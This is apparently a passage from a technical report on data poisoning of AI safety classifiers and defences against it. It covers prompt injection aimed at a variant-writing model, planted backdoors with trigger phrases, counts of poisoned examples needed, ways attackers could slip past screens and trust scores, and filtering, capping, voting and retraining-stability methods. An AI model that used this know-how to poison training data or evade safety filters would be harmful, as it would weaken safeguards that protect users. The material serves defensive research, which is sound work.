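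A developer may also mistake blocks caused by poisoning for the effects of its own caution. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. It also set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Customers expect to be blocked on these subjects, and the developer could not tell from their complaints whether an attacker had made the problem worse.

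The biology safeguards also show how a developer can fix a classifier that blocks one subject too often. Anthropic's rewritten rules of August 2026, and the training data based on them, cut biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Data based on written rules gives attackers no text to corrupt, but the rewriting alone took several weeks, and the rules may not cover techniques that nobody has seen yet.

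### Screening submissions

The simplest defence is to check each submission for hidden instructions before the variant writer reads it. Huang and colleagues had another language model do this. It missed 10.3% of the corrupted submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones.

If 18 of the 900 submissions were corrupted, this screen would let about two through, and they would supply six or seven training examples, or about 0.1% of the total. It would also reject about 34 genuine attacks, which would make up about two-thirds of all rejections. Discarding them could lose the only example of a new technique. A safety team could instead read all 50 or so rejected submissions by hand, which would take about four hours at five minutes each.

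An attacker could respond by sending more submissions, and would need to send about 175 to get 18 corrupted ones past the screen. But the screen missed 24.1% of one type, so an attacker who discovered this and sent only that type would need about 75. The developer's chance of noticing would depend partly on how many submissions it accepted from one account.

Cleaning a corrupted submission works less well than rejecting it. When the screening model tried to remove the hidden instructions, it deleted the entire text in 35% of the cases it had correctly caught, and left traces of the instructions in 56%.

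Hidden instructions are difficult to spot because genuine jailbreaks also contain odd formatting and attempts to override a model's instructions. The usual checks on a reported jailbreak don't test for them. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, for example, rates how much a technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a corrupted submission could score highly and so get a faster response.

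### Protecting the variant writer

Huang and colleagues also replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. The false positive rate on professional law questions then fell from 98% to 0%.

That result comes from only one target and one kind of attack. Huang and colleagues wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to the new model. They warn that other researchers have already beaten SecAlign and similar defences with stronger attacks. They also expect automated methods to get past any variant writer, though they did not test this.

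A resistant model may also write less useful variants. Huang and colleagues suspect that a specialized rewriting model would rewrite less well than the most capable general models, and Peng and colleagues found that the classifier improved when a stronger model wrote the variants. The SecAlign test measured only false positives on law questions, so it is unclear whether the resulting classifier caught jailbreaks as well as before.

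Most of the danger seems to come from prompt injection. When the corrupted submissions mentioned a product but contained no hidden instructions, false positive rates for the targeted names were between 6% and 9.5%, compared with well over 90% for the full attack. Even the lower rates are too high for a classifier in production, so protecting the variant writer against injection would reduce the problem but not remove it.

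Another option is to check the variants before training on them. In the attacks that caused false positives, the variant writer produced plainly harmless text, such as an exam question about contracts. A separate model that saw this text without the attacker's submission should often recognize that the label was wrong. Sangfor already checks the labels of its generated examples automatically. Huang and colleagues discuss this kind of filter but did not test it, and they note that a strict one might also remove unusual variants that the classifier needs to learn from. Some jailbreaks are designed to look harmless, so the filter would make mistakes on the examples that matter most.

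A developer could also keep the attacker's words from the model that writes variants by having a person read the submission and give the model only a plain-language description of the technique. This would be slower, and the variants might miss details that made the attack work, but the attacker could no longer give the model instructions.

### Does speed have to make classifiers easier to poison?

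Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid response faces a "three-sided security dilemma", in which a system cannot simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalize well enough to remain useful for harmless requests, and resist manipulation of its training data.

This is a conjecture, which they make in the paper's closing statement on its wider impact without a proof or an experiment that varies the three properties and measures how each affects the others. They do show that one pipeline, with no special protection, was fast and easy to poison. Their SecAlign result is some evidence against the conjecture, since changing one model stopped the tested attack without adding a slow manual step.

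Updating a classifier after the first example of a technique gives that example more influence than it would have if the company waited for 30. Learning from a few examples also means generalizing from them, whether or not they were submitted honestly. Careful checking takes time, but it may add little to the total. In Anthropic's 2025 test, building and evaluating a classifier took less than three hours, while deploying it could take days. Four hours spent reading suspicious submissions would make little difference to an update that takes days to reach users, and reviewers could do much of that reading while the company prepared the release.

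## Limiting how much any contributor can change

Screening catches some bad submissions but misses others, and nobody can read every rating. A developer can also limit how much any one person can change the trained system. It can trust users according to their record, accept only a few items from each account, test an example's effect before keeping it, or write its own training data. Each method relies on an assumption about attackers that may be false.

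### Judging users by their record

Meta has published the most detailed work on how much to trust users, though it is several years old. When the company put BlenderBot 3 on the web in August 2022, it planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches on what people said to it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues wrote in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that this would require learning methods that can withstand hostile users.

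*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test for such methods. It trains a classifier on 200 messages from simulated users, who each contribute about ten and label them safe or unsafe. Half of the users are honest and half are trolls. The standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.

To find wrong labels, the team used a check like OpenAI's from 2022, in which models trained on part of the data predict the labels in the rest. The team could then drop every message whose label disagreed with the prediction, or all messages from any user whose labels did so too often.

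Dropping whole users wastes the good messages that trolls sometimes send. The team therefore also tried a softer method, which scores each message *x* partly on its own merits and partly on its author's record:

score(*x*) = α · *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) · *g*(the same user's other messages)

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between the two. The developer drops messages that score below a threshold. (Setting α to 1 ignores the user's record. The paper's text gives 0 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

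Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and the model gives a user's label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the developer keeps the message. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the developer drops the message. A filter that scored only the message would treat both cases the same.

The results below are the trained classifier's error rates. "Gaslight" trolls send only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a model to recognize, and mark them all as safe.

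| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop suspect users, then suspect messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft per-user score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove the trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the methods that combined a user's record with the individual message worked best. On 527 real messages sent to BlenderBot 3, the soft score also identified poor messages more accurately than scoring each message alone. The best method against standard trolls caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

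All of these filters made the classifier worse when the trolls were gaslighters. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the model meant to catch the wrong labels had learned from them. This case should worry a safety team most, because someone who wants jailbreaks to pass as harmless would behave in much the same way.

Trust scores assume that most contributors are honest and that bad ones keep misbehaving. An attacker can exploit the second assumption by rating honestly for months before submitting bad labels. With the settings above, if the model gives a bad label a probability of only 0.3 and the account's other labels average 0.9, the bad label scores 0.6 and stays in the training data. A filter based only on the message would have dropped it. Trust scores can also penalize honest people whose views or dialect the model handles badly, since they will often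 disagree with its predictions. The developer must also record which account supplied each item, which makes the data harder to anonymize.

### What Meta gained from real conversations

Meta used one of these filters on real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to predict whether a BlenderBot reply was good. Its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0% after they dropped users who disagreed with the model too often. This method removes whole users, and it had done worse in SafetyMix than methods that also look at individual messages.

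About 23,000 labels from paid reviewers produced a much better model, with an accuracy of 88.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, because paid reviewers also labelled the test. Adding thousands of free, filtered user ratings raised overall accuracy only slightly, to 89.2%. It also lowered accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones, which matters most to a safety team, from 90.4% to 87.6%.

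The conversations themselves were more useful once Meta could separate good replies from bad ones. Training a small version of the chatbot to imitate everything users wrote made its replies worse, and training it on all of its own past replies barely helped. It improved much more when the rating model labeled every past reply and Meta trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. In a final comparison, people judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies to be good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

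This training improved the small chatbot's replies but didn't always make them safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team raised it above 99% by adding examples in which the chatbot declines to discuss a sensitive subject, along with examples that discouraged it from declining in harmless conversations.

This is the clearest account of a developer scoring how trustworthy its users are and training on the data left after filtering, but the chatbot was experimental. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they score users this way. The later Meta team that trained on hearts did not filter out dishonest raters.

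### When consistent trolls are easier to correct

All of Meta's filters compare a user with a model that learned from the other users, so they can fail if the trolls outnumber the honest users. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposed having several people label each message and borrowing a method from essay grading, where some graders are stricter than others.

The method, called latent class analysis, sorts messages into two groups without using their text and estimates how often each user gives each label to messages in each group. A user who is wrong 95% of the time is then as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, because the developer can reverse the first user's labels. A user who labels at random provides no information.

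Ilagan simulated 50 users labelling 200 messages, with five users labelling each message. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the same proportion of trolls labelled at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

The calculation needs no expensive hardware, but users have to label more messages. They labelled about 20 each on average, which Ilagan says is five times what Meta's approach would have required. The labels alone also don't show which of the two groups is safe. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was, which would be wrong for a batch made up mostly of jailbreaks.

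A chatbot company would find this method hard to use on ordinary ratings, because usually only one person sees and rates a private conversation, and showing it to four strangers would seriously breach privacy. It could work for paid reviewers who label the same flagged conversations. But the method estimates only one pattern of errors for each person, so an attacker who labels honestly on every subject but one would still look like a good reviewer.

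### Caps on accounts

A simpler defence is to limit how many items each account can contribute, whatever its record. If 50 attacker accounts each send 200 items into a pool that also contains 90,000 items from honest users, the attackers' 10,000 items make up 10% of the pool.

A cap of five items per account leaves the attackers with 250. It also removes some honest items, because a few honest people contribute a lot. If about 80,000 honest items remain, the attackers' share falls to 0.3%. They would need about 162 accounts to reach 1%, compared with five without the cap.

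The attackers' share of the whole pool can be misleading, though. If all 250 of their items concern one subject, and only 300 honest items cover it, the attackers have written 45% of the data on that subject. A developer that wants to prevent this has to measure each contributor's share within each subject as well as in total.

Caps take almost no resources to run, but they discard data from the people who contribute most, who may include the most skilled testers. If a security researcher found 20 new jailbreaks, a cap of five per person would discard 15 of them. The developer can exempt people it has vetted, but one of them may turn out to be dishonest.

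A cap also relies on each account belonging to a different person. Attackers can open new accounts, buy them from resellers or use stolen ones, so the protection depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get another account. Stolen accounts are especially useful because their history of honest use would also earn them a good trust score. Phone or payment checks make new accounts harder to get but don't stop someone who has taken over an old one. Counting accounts that share a payment card or network as one helps against careless attackers, but it may also count everyone in an office or university as one person.

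No large developer appears to publish a cap on how much training data can come from one account. Anthropic's bounty programme has a similar effect because it admits only approved hackers.

### Why 0.3% may still be enough

The cap in the example reduced the attackers' share to 0.3%, but even that may be enough for an attack, because the number of examples attackers need may not grow with the size of the pool. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

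In one experiment, researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into models' training text to teach them to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Safety teams are more likely to face the situation in the study's second set of experiments, in which the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a chosen phrase was present. In another, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after the phrase. Here, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number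 of poisoned examples needed by only about five, according to a formula the researchers fitted to these results.

The 250 items left after the cap are well above that range. If the result carried over exactly, the attackers in the example could still succeed, and doubling the honest data would hardly hinder them. The poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* were similarly hard to dilute. A cap of one item per account would leave the attackers with 50, at the bottom of the range. A developer setting a cap should therefore consider both the total number of items a determined group could supply and the share of the data they would make up.

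However, the result may not carry over. The attackers in the study could write the replies as well as the prompts. They planted simple backdoors set off by a fixed phrase, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the main finding as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Making a classifier wrongly block a whole subject is a different task, and could take more examples or fewer. The number needed also depends on the training settings. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to a sixteenth of its earlier value.

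Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In the German test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it completely. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted at the start would survive all the training stages a commercial model goes through.

Later training gives less protection against poisoned data if the attacker can contribute to more than one stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during safety tuning and then trained the model on preferences between pairs of replies. The attack almost never worked in the finished model if the preference data was clean, and the backdoor appeared to be gone. But it came back when the researchers also corrupted a small part of that data.

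In the smallest model, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 of them) and 1% of the preference pairs made the attack work nearly every time. Corrupting only preference pairs required 2% of them to get the same result. With another kind of preference training, which uses a separate reward model, corrupting either stage alone had little effect, but corrupting both restored the backdoor.

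These attackers, too, could write or reverse labels, and they used the same phrase at each stage. Still, a developer that checks each stage separately could conclude that each is safe when the combination is not. It would be better to apply a single limit to everything an account contributes, including reported jailbreaks, ratings and ordinary conversations.

### Testing what an example does

Another defence measures how each example affects the model, regardless of who sent it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a rule for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact. They trained a small filter with and without a candidate email, tested both versions on other emails, and rejected the candidate if it made the filter noticeably worse.

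The rule was meant to stop an attacker who sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. It caught all of these emails without rejecting any normal ones. But it could not detect an attack aimed at one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, because the emails used for testing contained nothing like that message.

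A classifier for chatbots would have the same blind spot. If a set of 1,000 harmless test prompts contains two about law, a poisoned classifier that blocks every law question would raise the share of prompts wrongly blocked by only 0.2 percentage points. To detect this, the developer would have to include enough harmless prompts on every subject an attacker might choose.

Testing one example at a time could also miss a modern attack, which may need dozens of examples that each do almost nothing alone. The spam filter didn't have this problem because a single email could contain a whole dictionary and do measurable damage on its own. Testing everything from one account or submission together would help, unless the attacker has spread the examples across many accounts.

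The method relies on clean test examples, and it takes a lot of compute because the developer has to retrain for every candidate or group of candidates. It can also reject honest examples. A strict version of the rule would have rejected the training data for Anthropic's 2025 update because of the extra false positives on biology questions.

### Dividing the data and taking a vote

The methods so far make successful poisoning less likely but don't rule it out. Splitting the data between several classifiers can provide a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi proposed the best-known version in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

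The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote on every prompt. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, so adding one example can't move the others. For user data, it makes sense to put everything from one account into the same part. An attacker with one account can then corrupt only one classifier and change one vote.

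Suppose there are nine classifiers, and seven vote that a prompt is harmless while two vote that it is harmful. If an attacker with two accounts corrupts two of the seven, the result is 5 to 4 and the prompt still passes. With three accounts, it could become 4 to 5, and the system would block the prompt. In general, with an odd number of classifiers and two possible answers, the verdict can withstand

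(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − 1) / 2

corrupted accounts, which is (7 − 2 − 1) / 2 = 2 in this case. A unanimous vote of nine would withstand four. The guarantee holds for any examples the attacker might write, including types of attack nobody has thought of.

The guarantee covers only the stability of the verdict. If all nine classifiers wrongly call a jailbreak harmless, that mistake is just as hard to change. The guarantee also fails if all parts share anything the attacker can influence. For example, if a language model writes 100 variants of a reported jailbreak and the developer scatters them across the parts, one submission can corrupt every vote, so the variants have to stay in the same part as the original. The guarantee also doesn't cover the pre-trained model that all nine classifiers probably share.

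The method needs many classifiers to withstand a large attack. To be certain of withstanding the 50 accounts in the earlier example, the developer would need at least 101 classifiers that all agree. Each would learn from only about 800 of the 80,000 honest items, and would probably be much less accurate than a single classifier trained on all of them. The developer would also have to run all 101 classifiers on every prompt, or train one classifier to imitate their vote and give up the guarantee.

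With nine classifiers, the 50 accounts would probably reach every part, and the guarantee would not apply. But each classifier would be trained on only about 28 of the 250 attacker items, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the attacks on GPT-3.5 needed, so dividing the data may help even without the guarantee. This comparison is rough because the attacks are of different kinds, and a classifier trained on fewer clean examples may also be easier to mislead.

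No large AI developer appears to have said that it applies either this method or the spam-filtering rejection rule to its users' data.

### Writing the training data from rules

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not training on users' words. Anthropic did this for its safeguards meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned written rules into training data.

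The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list what to block and what to allow. Under chemical weapons, for instance, the classifier should block help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then translates and rewords these examples and puts some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a contractor also supplied a fixed set of harmless queries.

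An attacker can't poison this data by rating replies or sending prompts, no matter how many accounts they have. A new jailbreak can still influence the classifier once someone describes the technique to the model that generates attacks, but the attacker's own text doesn't enter the data.

With this method, the developer has to trust, rather than users, the people who write the rules, the contractor, and the models that write the examples. If one of those models was trained on poisoned conversations, it could pass the damage on. Like other synthetic data, the examples cover only the cases that someone thought of. The developer also has to pay for a lot of generated text.

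Anthropic's training data may include some text written by outsiders. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, the two-stage system that begins with a probe. This system was trained on data made in the same way, but one test used only attacks by testers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which implies that attacks by other testers were used for training. Such testers are a much smaller group than the general public, and Anthropic can vet them.

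### What real traffic still adds

Anthropic still needed real conversations to find out how its classifiers would behave. The 2025 prototype withstood months of attacks by 183 active testers, none of whom found a single technique that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, because the developers had favoured security when they designed it and set its thresholds. After they added many more harmless categories to the rules and made other changes, the refusal rate fell to about 1.7%. A narrower version, covering only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

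The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during a month in which Anthropic ran it without letting it block anything. In its summary, Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, based on a 2025 figure of 0.38% that came from a small sample and that the company had described as not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third.

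Anthropic also used WildChat to set the score that triggers a block. In both cases, real conversations helped test or adjust the classifier without becoming training examples. An attacker who sent odd prompts during the test month could have slightly distorted the measured refusal rate, but could not have affected what the classifier learned.

Training on real traffic may still produce a better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues list data "more representative of production traffic" among possible improvements. The best evidence comes from the chatbot BlenderBot 3. Its original safety classifier, trained on public datasets written mostly by paid workers, scored 51 out of 100 on conversations from the chatbot's public release. The score is high only if a classifier finds most unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. The classifier scored 98 after Xu and colleagues added labelled conversations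 from the release to its training data.

The improvement looks larger than it was because the old classifier had been running during the release, so any unsafe replies in the data were ones it had already missed. On a public set of messages that people had written to fool a classifier, the new classifier scored 79, down from the old one's 86, although its scores on the other public sets stayed the same or rose slightly. Training on real conversations had made it better at recognizing what BlenderBot's users said but somewhat worse at recognizing attacks they had not tried.

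## Retraining repeatedly while attackers adapt

A classifier trained on real traffic also changes that traffic, so the next training set depends partly on the current classifier.

Repeatedly retraining a classifier on user traffic can go wrong in three ways. Attackers move to whatever the classifier misses, so each version faces attacks that its training data lacked. A classifier that labels its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because it labels a missed jailbreak as harmless and then trains on that label. The classifier can also come to block more harmless questions over time, because people whose harmless questions get blocked often leave or reword them, and nobody corrects the labels that mark those questions as harmful.

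### How attackers respond to a filter

Facebook saw attackers adapt in this way years before chatbots. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes phishers who used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then began checking the senders' IP addresses, which forced the phishers to send messages through networks of infected computers.

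Researchers call the general problem *strategic classification*. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, *Strategic Classification* (2015), one player publishes a classifier and the other responds to it. A person whose true features are *x* submits whichever *x′* gives the highest value of

*u*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *u*(*x′*) is what the classifier's decision about *x′* is worth to that person, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of changing *x* into *x′*. Finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. For one natural class of costs, though, Hardt and colleagues show how to come as close to the optimum as one likes.

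A safety team can apply this by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change. For example, an attacker can easily rewrite a request as verse, but can't stop asking for the dangerous information without giving up the attack.

Chatbot companies don't publish their classifiers, so attackers have to learn about them by trial and error. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a similar case, in which people estimate a secret classifier from data they can observe.

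*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested such a game on spam. The filter added up the evidence from the words in an email, and a simulated spammer could insert up to 20 words to make a message look legitimate. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer responded and all 481 afterwards. A filter designed to account for the inserted words missed only 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages. However, this second filter was given the spammer's costs and strategy, which is an unrealistic advantage.

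The team then let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other. They never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When spammers added words typical of legitimate mail, the next filter learned to associate those words with spam, so the spammers stopped using them. The filter after that was trained on data where the words appeared only in legitimate mail, so it treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammers went back to using them.

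### When repeated retraining settles

Retraining can also stabilize. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when it does. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

In their model, each round of retraining chooses

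θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over examples *z* from *D*(θₜ)

where

- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and θₜ for their values in round *t*;
- *z* is one example, such as a prompt and its label;
- ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss, which measures how wrong model θ is on that example;
- *D*(θₜ) is the mix of examples that arrives while model θₜ is in use.

Whether this settles depends on three further numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

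distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two datasets is the least effort needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. The second number, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the example changes. The third, γ, measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A larger γ means the data determine the best model more clearly.

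Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. The final model is *stable*, meaning retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

A stable classifier can still miss many attacks, because stability only means that it is the best classifier for the traffic that results from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the one that would do best once everyone has responded to it, but even the best model may not be good enough.

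### Why attackers probably break the conditions

The condition on ε requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. But attackers often respond abruptly. A slight update can stop a jailbreak from working, and everyone using it may then switch to another. No value of ε, however large, covers a jump like this.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least one half, every outcome is 0. If it is lower, every outcome is 1. Retraining makes the number alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and every prediction has the maximum loss of 1. Keeping the number at one half without retraining would have given a loss of only 0.25.

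Many people copy the same jailbreaks from the same websites, so attackers are likely to switch techniques together. If thousands of them gave up on a technique at different times, the total would change more smoothly.

The conditions are doubtful for other reasons too. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) points out that ε grows when people can change their features more easily. Rewording a prompt is very easy. The loss of a large neural network also generally lacks the single-bowl shape that the condition on γ requires. Finally, the theory requires the same model to produce the same data whenever it is released, but attackers remember what they have learned, so the same model may produce different data the next time.

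Honest users make retraining more stable because most of them don't change their prompts in response to the classifier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the data never changes in response to the model, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Harmless prompts make up nearly all of a chatbot's traffic, which suggests a very high α. But safety teams often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which lowers α to about half. Even a high α doesn't help if the rest of the data changes in sudden jumps.

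If these conditions fail, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, but it won't necessarily cycle. Another approach doesn't require it to settle. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) compares a series of classifiers with the best single classifier in hindsight, allowing for how people would have responded to that classifier. This comparison makes sense even if an adversary chooses which people appear in each round.

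### Forgetting old attacks

In Dalvi and colleagues' work, spammers could return to old words partly because each new filter relied on a model trained only on the latest round of mail. Attackers can likewise return to old jailbreaks when a safety model is retrained only on the latest traffic.

Suppose attackers know two techniques, role-play and coded text. In each round, they send 1,000 attacks using whichever technique works better against the current classifier. The classifier misses 5% of attacks if its training data includes the technique and 80% if it doesn't. Reviewers later find and correctly label every attack. The first training set contains 1,000 role-play attacks.

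| Round | Attacks missed, training on the latest round only | Attacks missed, keeping old examples | Attack examples to train on, latest only / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 (coded text) | 800 (coded text) | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 (role-play) | 50 (either) | 1,000 / 2,000 |
| 3 | 800 (coded text) | 50 (either) | 1,000 / 3,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 900 | 3,000 / 6,000 |

The classifier trained only on the latest round is always fitted to the technique that attackers have just abandoned. Keeping old examples in the training set, which researchers call *replay*, prevents this but doubles the total amount of training over three rounds. After 52 weekly rounds, the team would have processed about 26 times as many attack examples as without replay.

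The team could instead keep 200 examples of each older technique. If 200 are enough to prevent forgetting, each later round would need 1,200 examples. But the team would have to recognize which examples belong to the same technique, and a rare technique might not have 200.

Real classifiers forget less completely than this one, especially if each version starts from the previous one. But *LFreeDA* (2025), a paper on a method for updating malware detectors, notes that algorithms that learn continually from new data tend to forget what they learned earlier.

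Replay has other drawbacks. It retains poisoned examples and personal data that a team keeping only recent data would eventually drop. Old labels can also become wrong when the rules change, as they did when Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) add that old examples can eventually outnumber recent ones so heavily that they dominate training.

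### When a classifier labels its own data

In the example, reviewers label every attack, which is usually too expensive. Many researchers have tried *self-labelling*, in which the current classifier labels new data and the next version learns from those labels.

Suppose a classifier can't distinguish between 300 prompts, of which reviewers have labelled 200 harmless and 100 harmful. Because most are labelled harmless, it labels any similar prompt harmless too. If it labels 300 more and they are added to the training examples, the share of the group labelled harmful falls from 33% to 17%. After another 300, it is 11%, although the real share of harmful prompts hasn't changed.

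Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, show that regular human labelling limits this effect. If people label *m* new examples in each round and the model labels *k*, the skew in the model's answers stays below

((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ

where δ is the most that training adds to the skew already in the data. If people label 100 of every 1,000 new examples, the limit is 10δ. If they label 500, it is 2δ. If they label none, there is no limit. The result assumes that what people send doesn't depend on the model, so it covers a classifier confirming its own mistakes but not attackers who respond to it.

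Self-labelling has sometimes failed badly in malware detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how this happened to DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself without human labels. When a later study tested it with a more realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps, its performance collapsed as it learned from its own errors. An improved version also got worse quickly when it relied only on its own labels. *MORPH* (2024) found that updating this improved version made it less accurate than leaving it unchanged.

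Minnei and colleagues had experts label the files most useful for training, retrained the detector, and only then used it to label the files it classified with high confidence. This worked about as well as having experts label every file, with up to 90% less human labelling.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet and colleagues, is the most direct test of self-labelling on jailbreaks. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector left unchanged got steadily worse over nine months.

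The timing of the jailbreaks is partly simulated. About 3,000 of them come from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the team drew ten templates at random, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and paired them with harmful requests. The other 900 jailbreaks come from forums and similar sites.

The detector is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The team first trained it on human-labelled data, usually one month's worth. Each week after that, it labelled all the new prompts, and the team retrained it on everything collected so far. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed.

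| Human labels at the start | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

After a month of human labels, retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones. After only a week of human labels, the detector's own labels were much less useful, and at a false positive rate of 1% the retrained detector did slightly worse than one that was never updated. The team ran most of the variations only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

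The detector also did worse when the team retrained it on only the half of the data that it had classified with the least confidence. It missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when retrained on all the data. Using half the data would have saved computing time, but the detector did no better than one that was never retrained.

Piet and colleagues attribute the good results to how slowly jailbreaks changed during 2023. The small number of templates must also have helped, because the detector often saw the same template again with a different request. When they tested the detector on two automated attack methods that weren't in the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks.

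The study didn't test deliberate poisoning. Piet and colleagues write that self-training did not poison the detector, but they mean that the detector's own wrong labels didn't make it collapse. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. A real attacker could send many versions of a jailbreak that the detector labels harmless. Self-training would then add them to the training data as harmless examples, which could make the technique even harder to catch.

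The data is also almost three years old. It includes only single-prompt attacks that people wrote by hand and that work with any harmful request. Attackers now have capable AI models to help find new techniques, so jailbreaks may change much faster than they did in 2023. The results show that self-labelling can work when attacks change slowly, but they don't justify using it without human checks today.

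### Harmless users who don't come back

Repeated retraining can make a classifier increasingly cautious even if no attacker adapts. Suppose people send 1,000 harmless questions about locks and 50 attacks on the same subject each week. The classifier catches all the attacks but also blocks 10% of the harmless questions. Nobody checks the blocked prompts, so the team records them all as harmful, and the people who were wrongly blocked don't return.

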